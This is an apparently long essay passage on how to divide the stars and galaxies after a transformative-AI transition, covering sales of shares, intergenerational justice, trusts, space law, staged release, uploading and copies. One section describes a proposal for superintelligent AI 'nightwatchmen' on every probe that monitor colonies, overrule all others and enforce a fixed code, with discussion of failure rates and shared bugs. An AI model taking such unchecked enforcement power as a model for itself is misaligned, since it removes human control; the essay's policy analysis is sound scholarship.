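A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that this many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade them. Buying everyone's claim at the top price would take all the world's assets. If most people wanted more than $62,500, most claims would stay with their original owners, even if a few people still bought millions of galaxies.

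### Whether people should be able to sell

The main objection to these sales is that someone who happened to be poor when AI arrived would stay poor relative to the buyers for ever, as would anyone who inherited from her. The critic of the epilogue adds that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when AI arrives, they have reason now to take reckless risks to get rich first, and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains. The critic reports that the supplement raises a similar concern about dividing the future by bargaining power.

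The critic's solution is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell one, borrow against it or grant a thousand-year lease on it. The law already forbids people to sell their organs or themselves, and in the United States they generally can't sign away their Social Security benefits. A ban would also prevent a repeat of the Russian voucher sales of the 1990s. The critic expects that nearly everyone would eventually find a use for a galaxy, even if only to mine it and send the output home, although nothing from the most distant galaxies could ever get here.

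A strict ban on transfers, however, could be worse for later beings than a free market. It would stop an owner from selling her galaxy to a billionaire, but also from giving it to her grandchildren or to digital minds that needed somewhere to live. If people alive at the transition had exclusive ownership of the universe, the ban would reserve it for them even when they wanted to share it. An inalienable share would need at least an exception for gifts to people born later, and perhaps a rule that returned it to common ownership if its owner died.

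Goldstein and Salib argue for letting people trade, because markets move resources to whoever values them most, so the first distribution needn't be permanent. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. If an owner hoards something, other people have a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a company that grows too powerful.

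Goldstein and Salib also object to very small holdings. If a project needs a thousand neighbouring stars, each with a different owner who is 99% likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 23,000. Any owner could also hold out for a huge payment. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if whoever arrives first keeps what they take.

Their history is less reassuring about galaxies. Other energy sources could compete with Rockefeller's oil, but nobody can invent a substitute for matter and energy in general. Rockefeller also died, and his fortune passed to many heirs, whereas a galaxy's owner might live for millions of years. And no court could easily break up a holding a billion light years away. Their objection to small holdings also conflicts with their own prediction that AI will make bargaining very easy. If it does, equal shares would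 do little harm, because owners could combine them whenever it was worthwhile.

People can gain from trade, though, especially when they want different things. A man who only wants to live comfortably near Earth could get a nicer home by trading his distant galaxies to someone who wants to create as many happy minds as possible. According to Goldstein and Salib, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that trade could end if everyone wanted as many resources as possible and didn't care when they got them, since one party could then gain only if another lost. Goldstein and Salib answer that the parties could still specialize. If one civilization is better at designing engines and another at building computers, each can get more out of its own galaxies by trading designs.

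Trades over such distances would be hard to police. Forethought imagines a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl devotes some of his resources to creating pleasure, which Andy cares about, and Andy runs copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep doing his part for two million years before he finds out. Forethought suggests that the AI nightwatchmen on each probe could enforce such contracts.

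One option between banning all sales and allowing all of them is to give each living person 12.5 million stars that she can't lose and let her trade whatever else she receives. This would protect her from losing everything in a foolish sale while taking little from anyone else, and 12.5 million stars should be enough for most purposes. A few people could still buy nearly all the rest. A limit on how much anyone can own would address that more directly than a ban on selling, and would still let people with modest wants benefit from trading galaxies they don't need.

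### Whether justice requires it

People can support a generous share because they think the living have a right to it, or because it takes only a small part of the resources to stop the living from fighting over everything. Both reasons support the policy as long as the living are powerful. If the living become too weak to cause trouble, only the first reason still applies, because nobody needs their agreement.

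*Open Thread 415* predicts that charity and government welfare will provide for people who own nothing. If the economy grew a million-fold, 0.0001% of its wealth would keep everyone as well off as they are now. That share is small enough that people may well give it voluntarily, but those who depended on this generosity would have no grounds to complain if it stopped.

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* sets a more demanding standard. It argues that anyone who starts a process of rapid AI self-improvement should let every living person choose to move to a galaxy where AI does nothing except enforce a ban on AI. People there would wake up on a planet as much like the old Earth as possible, cut off from the rest of the universe. The essay also holds that the process would have failed massively if each living person didn't control at least a thousandth of an equal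 share of everything within reach. With 10²¹ stars, that is 125 million stars each, ten times as much as policy C provides, but only 0.1% of the total.

The essay argues in part that each existing person could grow into something unique, and that this deserves much more respect than what merely possible people might become. This resembles the person-affecting views and has the same weakness, because people born later will be just as real. Its better argument is that if some people end the world everyone else was living in, they should at least leave the others a way to carry on with their old lives. Later beings wouldn't share this claim of justice, since they never had those lives to lose. The claim would justify a planet, or a galaxy for everyone who wanted to go, but it is hard to see how it could justify 125 million stars for each person.

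Later people have needs just as living people do, so a claim based on need gives the living no priority. If everyone should be guaranteed enough to live well, and a star is plenty, then giving 10¹⁶ people a star each would use only 0.001% of the total. There wouldn't be enough stars for 10³⁰ people, but many of them would presumably be digital minds that needed far less than a star.

Living people have special claims of justice for the risk they bore and the world they lost, but these come to much less than a star each. The rest of a generous share has to be justified by other good reasons: it would take little from others, it would prevent disputes, and the living may have a stronger claim than these arguments support. Once living people had accepted the offer and given up their claims to everything else, breaking the agreement would be unjust, even if it had been made only out of prudence.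 Later beings would not have agreed to anything, so their duty to honour the agreement would depend on whether its terms were fair to them. They would have good reason to reject an agreement that took half the stars from them, but little reason to object to one that took 0.01%.

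## Holding cosmic resources in trust

If living people keep 0.01% of the stars, someone has to look after the other 99.99% until their intended owners exist. At first, only living people and any AIs they build for the purpose could do this. They could act as trustees, who would control the galaxies without owning them and would have to use them for the benefit of others.

### How a trust works

Suppose a woman transfers land and shares to a friend, who must manage them for the woman's grandchildren. The friend is the trustee and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. The friend legally owns the property and can sell it or rent it out, but she has to use the proceeds for the grandchildren.

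Her main duty is loyalty, which means acting in the children's interests and not her own. English courts have enforced this duty strictly since *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give up the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. He thought that if trustees could keep such leases, few would renew them for anyone else.

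Later beings are in much the same position as the child, because they can't take a galaxy now, whatever living people do. On the reasoning in *Keech*, their inability to take it doesn't free living people to do so. But the trustee in that case had already accepted his duties, whereas a defender of exclusive ownership would deny that living people have any such duties.

A trustee also has a duty of care to manage the property sensibly and be fair to beneficiaries whose interests conflict. A typical trust pays its income to a widow for life and then gives the capital to her children. If the trustee buys only risky, high-interest bonds, the widow receives more income, but the children may inherit less. The terms therefore usually limit how much of the capital anyone may spend.

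Using a star's light is like spending a trust's income, since the star shines whether or not anyone collects the light, while dismantling the star is like spending the capital. But shining also depletes the capital. The Sun burns roughly one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year, so a careful trustee with enough time might have to dismantle some stars to save their fuel.

Beneficiaries can enforce these duties in court. A judge can remove a trustee, make her repay losses, or make her give up improper profits. If some beneficiaries haven't been born, the court can appoint someone to represent them. Charitable trusts often have no particular beneficiaries, so a public official such as an attorney general can sue.

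### From usufruct to the planetary trust

Thomas Jefferson applied a similar idea to whole generations. His 1789 letter to Madison, which argues that laws should expire after 19 years, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". In Roman law, a usufruct was a right to use another person's property and keep what it produced, without damaging the property. Someone with a usufruct over an olive grove could sell the olives but not cut down the trees.

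Jefferson was thinking mostly about debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from the bankers of Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, and leaving later French people to pay interest for ever. To prevent this, he wanted debts and laws to lapse once most of the adults who had agreed to them were dead. He calculated from mortality tables that this would take 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

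Madison replied that some debts pay for things that later people enjoy, and suggested that America's debt from its war of independence was such a debt. In these cases, it can be fair for later people to help repay it. Trustees at the AI transition could likewise claim compensation from the trust for the risk they bore, as an ordinary trustee can claim her expenses, but this would be a tiny part of the endowment.

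A usufruct works less well for things that people use up. Roman lawyers let the holder consume wine and grain if he gave security for returning the same amount later. Nobody could give such security for a galaxy's gas, because there is nowhere to get more. A limit on how much each generation may use would have to take the place of the security.

The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss developed the idea of a "planetary trust" in the 1980s, most fully in her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Each generation is a beneficiary of what earlier ones left and a trustee for later ones. It has three duties:

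- It should conserve options, by keeping natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to solve their own problems and live by their own values.
- It should conserve quality, by passing the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.
- It should conserve access, by giving its own members fair use of the inheritance and preserving that use for their successors.

The duty to conserve options would forbid living people to fill every galaxy with copies of the one kind of mind they prefer. The duty to conserve access would rule out a settlement programme that only its first shareholders could join. The duty to conserve quality is harder to apply, because using a star's fuel always leaves less of it, but it could still mean leaving each later generation its share.

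Brown Weiss also responds to the non-identity problem by arguing that these rights belong to generations as groups, so it doesn't matter which individuals are born. This will not convince people who doubt that a group can be wronged when none of its members is.

The planetary trust relies partly on the fact that living people inherited the Earth and should pass it on. They did not inherit galaxies such as Andromeda, so a trust for the galaxies has to rest on what later beings are owed as people with needs and interests of their own. Similarly, a court sometimes imposes a trust on someone who never agreed to one, because it would be unfair for him to keep the property.

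### What space law says

Space law already resembles a trust, though it has no trustee. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and calls this "the province of all mankind" (United Nations, 2002). Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, occupation or any other means. The treaty partly covers companies too, because Article VI makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising them.

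The United Nations' 1979 Moon Agreement goes much further than the Outer Space Treaty. It makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No country, company or person may own these resources while they are still in the ground. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, the agreement also explicitly requires due regard for "present and future generations".

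But the Moon Agreement has only 17 parties. France and India signed it without ratifying it, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. Sandler (2025) notes in *Governing Outer Space* that no spacefaring power has ratified it.

Several countries let people own what they extract in space. A 2015 American law lets citizens possess, use and sell resources they recover there, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. Japan and the United Arab Emirates have followed. In 2020 NASA hired a Japanese company and its Luxembourg subsidiary to collect lunar soil and sell it to the agency. Defenders of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Some governments and lawyers consider the laws incompatible with Article II, according to Sandler, while others accept mining but want the miners to share the proceeds.

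The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that the United States launched in 2020, take the American position that extracting resources doesn't amount to claiming sovereignty. Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign them in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*), and more than four times as many countries have now signed the Accords as have joined the Moon Agreement. This support may not be enough to make the position customary law. The signatories don't include every major space power, and customary law requires countries to follow a practice because they believe it is legally binding.

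### What the law leaves open about other stars

The Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system, so its common-heritage clause doesn't cover other stars. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has no such limit. Read literally, it bars any country from claiming the Andromeda galaxy as well as the Moon.

The American rule on extraction could make that protection almost worthless. A company that may own whatever it removes from an asteroid could take the whole asteroid without owning it first. Machines that could dismantle planets and collect all of a star's light could likewise use up a galaxy without anyone appropriating it. The fishing comparison fails here too, because stars don't reproduce as fish do.

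The treaty also leaves out much that a trust would need. It doesn't mention later generations, and it's unclear whether "all mankind" includes digital minds. No body is responsible for dividing resources. Any country can withdraw with a year's notice and could then launch probes before others had agreed on a response.

Sandler thinks a new treaty is unrealistic, since more than 110 parties would have to agree to it. He proposes regular conferences where parties to the existing treaty would settle what its terms mean, without each country having to ratify the result. He has mining, debris and satellite collisions in mind, but such a conference could also decide whether dismantling a star system counts as appropriating it. Countries would find it easier to agree on that question now, while nobody can dismantle one.

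### Delaying settlement

MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought lists questions people would need to answer before dividing the galaxies. Should past generations, future generations and digital minds get shares? What about people who have no interest in owning a star? How many star systems should remain as nature reserves? MacAskill doesn't know, and thinks that without an answer the likely outcome is "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them.

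MacAskill suggests delaying settlement while people think. Countries could ban certain uses of space or require international approval for them. These restrictions could start only when needed, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Any new space law could include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, except for missions that inspectors had confirmed were scientific. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone in government expects to need it.

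He also recommends temporary agreements and gives the example of Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The first terms were temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

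MacAskill himself expects the world not to delay. There may be only a few years between people realising that settlement is coming and the first launches. A ban is also hard to keep in place. *Introducing Plan A* warns that a long agreement to slow AI down could collapse, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before expiring in 2026. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted longer than either, but so far nobody has had much to gain by breaking it.

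Living people would not have to be poor while they waited. If the trust covered only other stars, people could still use the Sun. Its output, divided among 8 billion people, would give each person more than 2,000 times the energy the whole world uses today.

### Releasing the galaxies in stages

A trust could also release resources gradually. The space supplement to *AI 2040* considers distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. With 10²¹ stars in total, the first tenth would give each living person 12.5 billion of them, a thousand times as many as Shulman and Bostrom's policy C would.

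If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would be released after 10 billion years. The table shows how much of today's total the expansion of space would have put out of reach by then if nobody had sent any probes.

| Release | Years from now | Galaxies already out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Second tenth | 100 | 0.000002% |
| Third tenth | 1,000 | 0.00002% |
| Sixth tenth | 1 million | 0.02% |
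| Eighth tenth | 100 million | 2% |
| Ninth tenth | 1 billion | 17% |
| Last tenth | 10 billion | More than 80% |

The early delays would waste almost nothing, but the last two would waste a lot. Trustees could avoid most of the loss by sending probes ahead and choosing the owners later. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed to a galaxy a billion light years away would arrive about 10 million years after a light signal sent at the same time. People on Earth would therefore have about 10 million years after the launch to decide who should own the galaxy and still get the news there before the probe. For Andromeda they would have about 25,000 years.

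A critic of the plan's epilogue suggests dividing space by distance instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further shell, 1,000 light years thick. That first sphere holds something like ten million stars, or one for every 800 living people, so nearly everything would be left for later rounds. Shells of equal thickness are an odd unit, though. More than 2,000 of them between the Milky Way and Andromeda would contain only a few small galaxies. (The critic says the idea took only a few minutes, and isn't attached to the details.)

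Both schemes let people correct mistakes between rounds, which they couldn't do after a single permanent division. They also give people a reason to prepare for the next round. One commenter thought the process would break down because people would clone themselves to win more. The critic replied that a person and her clones could count as one claimant, but that rule doesn't help if she creates new minds that are loyal to her without being clones. Winners of early rounds could also use their resources to become cleverer and more powerful than everyone else, so later rounds would need to handicap them in some way.

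### An enforcer on every probe

None of these terms matter if a colony a million light years away can ignore them. On Earth, governments enforce the law mostly by catching people after they have broken it. In August 2026, Forethought argued that this would fail between galaxies, both because news travels so slowly and because each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on a distant war. Punishment would also be useless against someone who had found a way to destroy the universe, if physics allows it.

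Forethought's AI nightwatchmen, named after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts, would work like this:

1. Before any probe leaves, people agree on a short code, which forbids seizing other people's resources, endangering the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale.
2. Each probe carries a superintelligent AI that enforces the code and always stays powerful enough to overrule everyone else in the colony, including other AIs.
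3. It monitors large factories and computers, and lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself.
4. It changes the code only on instructions from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone.
5. In all other matters, the colonists govern themselves.

A trust could add its own terms to the code, such as a date before which nobody may use a particular galaxy. Forethought mentions that the enforcers might also collect taxes, which could fund impartial moral purposes. But an enforcer would protect exclusive ownership by the living just as reliably as it would protect a trust. Choosing good terms therefore matters more if an enforcer can make them last.

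Enforcement would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each of 20 billion galaxies had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of its enforcer failing, about 20 would fail, and the chance that none did would be roughly one in 500 million. Identical enforcers might all share the same bug. Giving them different designs would prevent that, but would make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. Forethought accepts that this trade-off can't be avoided completely.

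Surveillance is another drawback, and a code that was hard to change could preserve a moral mistake. Forethought's answer is to keep the code narrow, choose it only after long reflection, and let the enforcers switch themselves off once the expansion of space has carried the galaxies too far apart for their inhabitants to harm one another. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if there were no way to guarantee that the enforcers would stick to the code.

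Updating the code would also be slow, since asking people in Andromeda to vote on a change and getting their answer would take five million years. And the scheme works only if every probe carries an enforcer, so someone would first have to control all launches from the solar system. A single illegal probe travelling at close to the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch.

### Who would hold the trustees to account

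Steiner's objection that nobody can enforce a right before she exists applies to trusts too. Ordinary law avoids this problem by letting someone else enforce the right. In *Oposa v Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed children to sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and generations not yet born, though the ruling only let the case go ahead.

A court oversees a family trust, however, while nobody has authority over humanity as a whole. Living people would appoint the judges and could dismiss any advocate who became inconvenient. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term. An AI advocate that nobody had the authority to dismiss would be harder to remove, and an enforcer that followed a fixed code would be harder still, but living people would choose the instructions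 for both.

Trustees would be strongly tempted to enrich themselves, since a management fee of one galaxy in a thousand would give them 20 million galaxies. Eight billion people can't run a trust together, so a few governments or companies would probably do most of the work, and they might cheat living people as readily as later beings. The girl in Azerbaijan would need protection from whoever ran the trust, even though she was officially a trustee herself.

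Brown Weiss's arrangement makes every generation both trustee and beneficiary, which worsens this problem because trustees who decide how much to use are partly deciding how much they themselves receive. The best remedy is probably to fix each living person's share before the trust begins, for example at 12.5 million stars, and forbid them to take more. That would give them much less reason to steal the rest, though they might still neglect it.

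### Whose values the trust would preserve

Even honest trustees would have to decide what counts as a benefit and who the beneficiaries are. Unlike ordinary trustees, they could also influence which beneficiaries came to exist. For example, a generation that wanted a universe full of Catholics or utilitarians could create those people and look after them well, without stealing anything.

Lawyers have long worried about the dead controlling property in this way. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, interests in a trust had to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Many American states have relaxed or abolished the rule. Even where it survives, it would be a weak safeguard after the transition, because if people lived for 1,400 years, a trust could tie up a galaxy for that long without violating the rule.

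Laws that expire unless renewed are a better safeguard, but how well they work depends greatly on what happens when they expire. If a ban on settlement lapses after 20 years and anyone may then take whatever they can reach, the country with the fastest probes only has to block the renewal. If the galaxies instead stay closed until people agree to open them, that country has to negotiate. However, a minority could then keep them closed, which would do little harm over a few thousand years but a lot over a billion.

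Trustees will have some influence on what comes later even if they leave the galaxies empty or let whoever arrives first take them. But trustees can prefer decisions that others can reverse. Reserving a galaxy for a later vote leaves more options open than giving it to an owner, and far more than filling it with minds designed never to change their opinions.

### Authority in place of ownership

A sceptic could say that a trust only gives the living their priority in another form. They would still decide what happened to the universe, even though they didn't own it, and later beings would have to live with the result. For someone who cares more about how the universe turns out than about living in luxury, that control may be more valuable than ownership.

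Defenders of trusteeship can answer that someone has to make the first decisions, and only living people are there to make them. A surgeon decides what happens to an unconscious patient for the same reason, without gaining ownership of the patient's body. The comparison works as long as the authority is limited to decisions that can't wait. That includes preventing a race for the galaxies, but not deciding who will own one of them in a billion years.

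American tax law has a useful test for when authority over property amounts to ownership. People sometimes leave property in a trust and let someone else choose who receives it. If that person may give the property to herself, the law generally taxes her estate as though she had owned it, but it generally doesn't if she may give it only to other people. By that test, living people who could vote themselves more galaxies would be owners, even if they called themselves trustees. If their share were fixed and they had no claim on the rest, they would be real trustees.

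Their authority would also pass to others fairly quickly if everyone born later could vote. At today's birth rate, adults born after the transition would outnumber the people who lived through it in about 80 years, even if nobody died. Waiting a century before making any permanent decision would put later people in the majority while giving up very little. Digital minds could shift the majority much faster, so people would need to agree on who could vote before anyone could quickly create enough of them to form a majority.

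## Whether living people could use everything themselves

Giving living people a generous share of the universe could satisfy them and still leave most of it for others only if a star, or a few million stars, would give each person nearly everything she could want. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* assumes this and expects the universe to satisfy the commenter's own selfish desires "almost immediately", leaving the rest for other minds. This is plausible for desires like houses and holidays, but people could also use resources to live longer, run their minds on faster or larger computers, or copy themselves, and it is much less obvious when they would have enough.

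### How much life a star could support

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If a computer could run a mind as efficiently as a brain does, the light of one Sun-like star could power

4 × 10²⁶ / 20 = 2 × 10²⁵ minds

at the same time. That is close to Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵, which he based on a brain's operations instead of its energy.

For someone who wants a long life, a star's total energy matters more than its power. A Sun-like star shines for about 10 billion years, long enough to provide 2 × 10³⁵ years of thought. One mind running at ordinary speed would use almost none of this before the star burned out, so someone who wanted to use the rest would have to store the energy, or take the star apart and fuse its hydrogen slowly.

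If she could do that without losses, her lifespan would be the energy she owned divided by the energy she used each year. Thinking turns usable energy into waste heat, so she can't use the same energy twice. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) see a plausible case for giving everybody at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. If there are 10²¹ stars, each person would get a million of them, enough for 2 × 10⁴¹ years. A galaxy of 100 billion Sun-like stars would provide 2 × 10⁴⁶ years, and a thousand such galaxies 2 × 10⁴⁹, though most real stars are dimmer than the Sun. A critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue therefore complains that people with one galaxy would be condemned to die about a thousand times sooner than people with a thousand.

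The arithmetic behind the ratio is right, but a single person might not be able to live that long. To use most of the matter in a thousand galaxies, their owner would have to either bring it together before the expansion of space separated the galaxies, which would use a great deal of energy, or live a separate life in each galaxy.

Matter may not last long enough either. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions that protons might decay. Nobody knows whether they do, but experiments suggest that they last more than 10³⁴ years on average. If their average lifetime were 10³⁵ years, the owner's fuel would be disappearing around the time she finished her first star. A second star would add little to her life unless she ran faster or made copies.

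Running a human brain with today's technology would also take far more than 20 watts. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, running one in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end 2023 AI chips. At 700 watts each, 20,000 chips would use 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much as a brain. Even at that efficiency, a single star could power more than three billion minds for every person alive.

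### Longer lives in human bodies

The most familiar way for people to use more resources would be to live longer with medicine that stopped ageing, but this would take very little. Someone who lived for the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model and consumed 10 kilowatts, like a person in a rich country today, would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in a trillionth of a second.

Nobody can stop human ageing yet, and stopping it would not be enough for a really long life. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, fewer than one person in a million would reach age 20,000. To live for billions of years, people would also have to avoid almost every accident, murder and war, or keep a backup from which someone could restore them.

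### What uploading assumes

A backup would require uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to behave like the original, from an emulation, which has to behave that way for the same internal reasons. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs an emulation. A language model trained on her diary could imitate her style, but if a friend asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up.

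The most advanced brain emulations so far are of flies. One model of a whole fruit-fly brain agreed with 91% of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a replica of 139,255 fly neurons making a simulated body walk and groom itself, though Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the replica can't form memories. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses, the connections between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

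Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, or 20 to 50 years later if things go badly. It would probably combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any one person. Advanced AI could speed this up a lot, but the 2026 memo estimates that the work would still take about a year or more, because someone would have to test the method on mice, then preserve, slice and image a physical brain. A wait of a few decades would matter far more to someone who is 85 today than to someone who expects to live for a thousand years.

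The biggest scientific gap is in how learning works. Researchers understand fairly well how neurons fire from moment to moment, but not how their connections change over hours and days. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be like a person on long-term medication, still recognizable but different in her moods and in what she learned from experience. Over ten thousand years, such a small error could turn her into someone else.

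Scanning destroys the brain, so it also matters whether the upload is the same person. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively say that uploading can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says a copy with similar memories is more like a twin who split off unusually late. If the commenter is right, a living person who uploads herself to use a galaxy dies, and a later being uses it instead.

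### Faster and larger minds

An upload could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a brain. Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling the speed would need about twice as much hardware until the technology approached its limits, so up to that point the benefits would grow in proportion to the hardware.

But running a mind faster doesn't make energy go further. A mind that fits a million years of thought into one calendar year also uses a million years' worth of energy. Its owner benefits because she can have those years before a war or an accident ends her life. She still couldn't use a star's energy as fast as the star emits it. At a brain's efficiency, a mind running a million times faster would use 20 megawatts, or one part in 20 billion billion of the Sun's output.

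A living person could also make her mind larger. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a mind's welfare grows faster or slower than the resources it uses as it gets bigger. If welfare grows more slowly, each addition to her mind benefits her less than the last. If it grows faster, she could want all the matter she can connect into one mind.

The speed of light limits how much one person could use. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit and roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A mind spread over a galaxy would therefore either think extremely slowly or work more like a civilization, with many local minds exchanging messages. Even a person who used the full power of one star would leave the rest of an equal share, about 125 billion stars, untouched. To use those as well, she would have to save them for an immensely long life or make copies of herself.

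### What the far future is worth to someone now

Suppose Clara is alive at the transition, uploads herself, and can expect to live for as long as her energy lasts. Whether she should want 125 billion stars instead of one depends partly on how much she has in common with the person who will use them.

Memory is one difficulty. By the 2026 memo's estimate, the full state of a human brain's synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. If Clara used 4 petabytes only to store her past and lived for the 2 × 10³⁵ years that one star allows, she could keep one bit for every six billion billion years. She could add more storage, but no practical amount would let her remember more than a tiny fraction of her life.

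Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), distinguishes two psychological relations between a person's earlier and later selves. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was 5, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 20, and at 20 she remembered being 5. Parfit thought that both relations matter, and that it needn't be irrational to care less about a future self who will have few direct links to us.

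The American philosopher Jeff McMahan built a similar idea into *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). The strength of what he calls a time-relative interest depends on how good a future event would be for someone and on how closely she is tied, psychologically, to the person who will enjoy it. This helps to explain why many people think it is worse for a 20-year-old to die than for a newborn, even though the newborn loses more years. (McMahan also thinks that a person survives only as long as enough of her brain does, so he would probably side with the commenter about uploading.)

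The effect on Clara's interest in extra stars depends on how her ties to the future weaken. In the table, a year counts in full if she is as closely tied to it as to tomorrow.

| How Clara's ties to her future change | One star | 125 billion stars |
|---|---|---|
| They halve every century | 144 years | 144 years |
| They stay full for a century, then shrink in inverse proportion to time | 7,800 years | 10,300 years |
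| They fall to 1% and stay there | 2 × 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ years |
| They never weaken | 2 × 10³⁵ years | 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ years |

If her ties halve every century, the first thousand years contain 99.9% of what she now has reason to want from an endless life, so the extra stars are worthless to her. In the second row, one star gives her about three quarters of the value of all 125 billion. But if even 1% of her ties last forever, almost all of the value lies in the distant future, and she would lose nearly all of it by accepting one star.

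It is hard to know which row is right. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that connectedness fades because information degrades as it passes through updates and compressed memories. Under the law of information theory he cites, processing can't add information about the original, but it doesn't always have to lose some. A computer with good error correction could preserve Clara's favourite memories for a very long time. But preserving a few memories in a mind that has otherwise changed completely seems more like keeping a family photograph than staying the same person. The first two rows of the table therefore seem more plausible, given how much a mind would have to forget.

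Clara could object that in ten thousand years she will want her next century as much as she wants this one. That is a good reason to care about her then. But we have the same reason to care about a person who will be born in ten thousand years, so it gives the future Clara no priority over that person.

### Boredom

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would not be worth having. His paper *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that if Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone like her. But if it changes enough to keep life interesting, her present hopes give her little reason to look forward to the life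 she would then lead.

John Martin Fischer replies in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain to prove that you can may be worth doing only once, but people go back to music, good food and friends for decades, and could do so indefinitely if they spaced these pleasures out. Fischer also points out that we already accept considerable change in our characters if it happens gradually and for reasons we understand.

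Technology could offer a more direct reply. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom wears down our pleasures, and that designers could make digital minds less prone to it. But they also warn that radically changing a human mind could destroy the identity of the person the change was meant to help, which is Williams's dilemma again.

Fischer seems right that a very long life needn't be dull, but the compromise doesn't depend on Williams being right about three hundred years. Even if Clara had enough of life only after a billion billion years, one star would still be far more than she could use. Only someone who would never have enough of life, and who would remain the same person throughout, has this kind of reason to want the rest.

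### Whether a copy adds anything for the original

Once a mind is software, copying it is easy, so copies could fill any number of galaxies. Some people would want this, such as Earl in Forethought's example, who trades resources for copies of himself in Andromeda. Others see little point in extra copies. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines an organization that no longer has the resources to run all of someone's identical copies. It can either keep a few running for certain or take a 99-to-1 gamble that saves all or none. The essay favors the safe option, on the grounds that losing some copies matters little as long as one survives.

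Hendrycks turns this intuition into a formula. A person's interest in an outcome is the sum of everybody's well-being, with each individual weighted by how much of the person's "pattern" (memories, values and relationships) that individual carries. Copies that carry the same part of the pattern divide its weight among them. A thousand identical Claras therefore count for a thousandth each, and together matter no more to Clara than one would. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*.

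Unlike a copy of a book, however, a copy of a person might feel something, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. A thousand happy Claras might therefore have a thousand times as much happiness as one, while giving the original Clara no more of what she wants for herself.

### Dividing resources among copies

A copy could count as the same claimant as the original, as a new person with her own claim, or as someone entitled to part of the original's share. Suppose ten people plan to divide 1,000 stars equally, and Clara makes 90 copies of herself before the division. If each copy counts as a new person with an equal claim, there are now 100 claimants with ten stars each. Clara and her copies get 910 stars between them, and the other nine people's shares fall from 100 stars each to ten.

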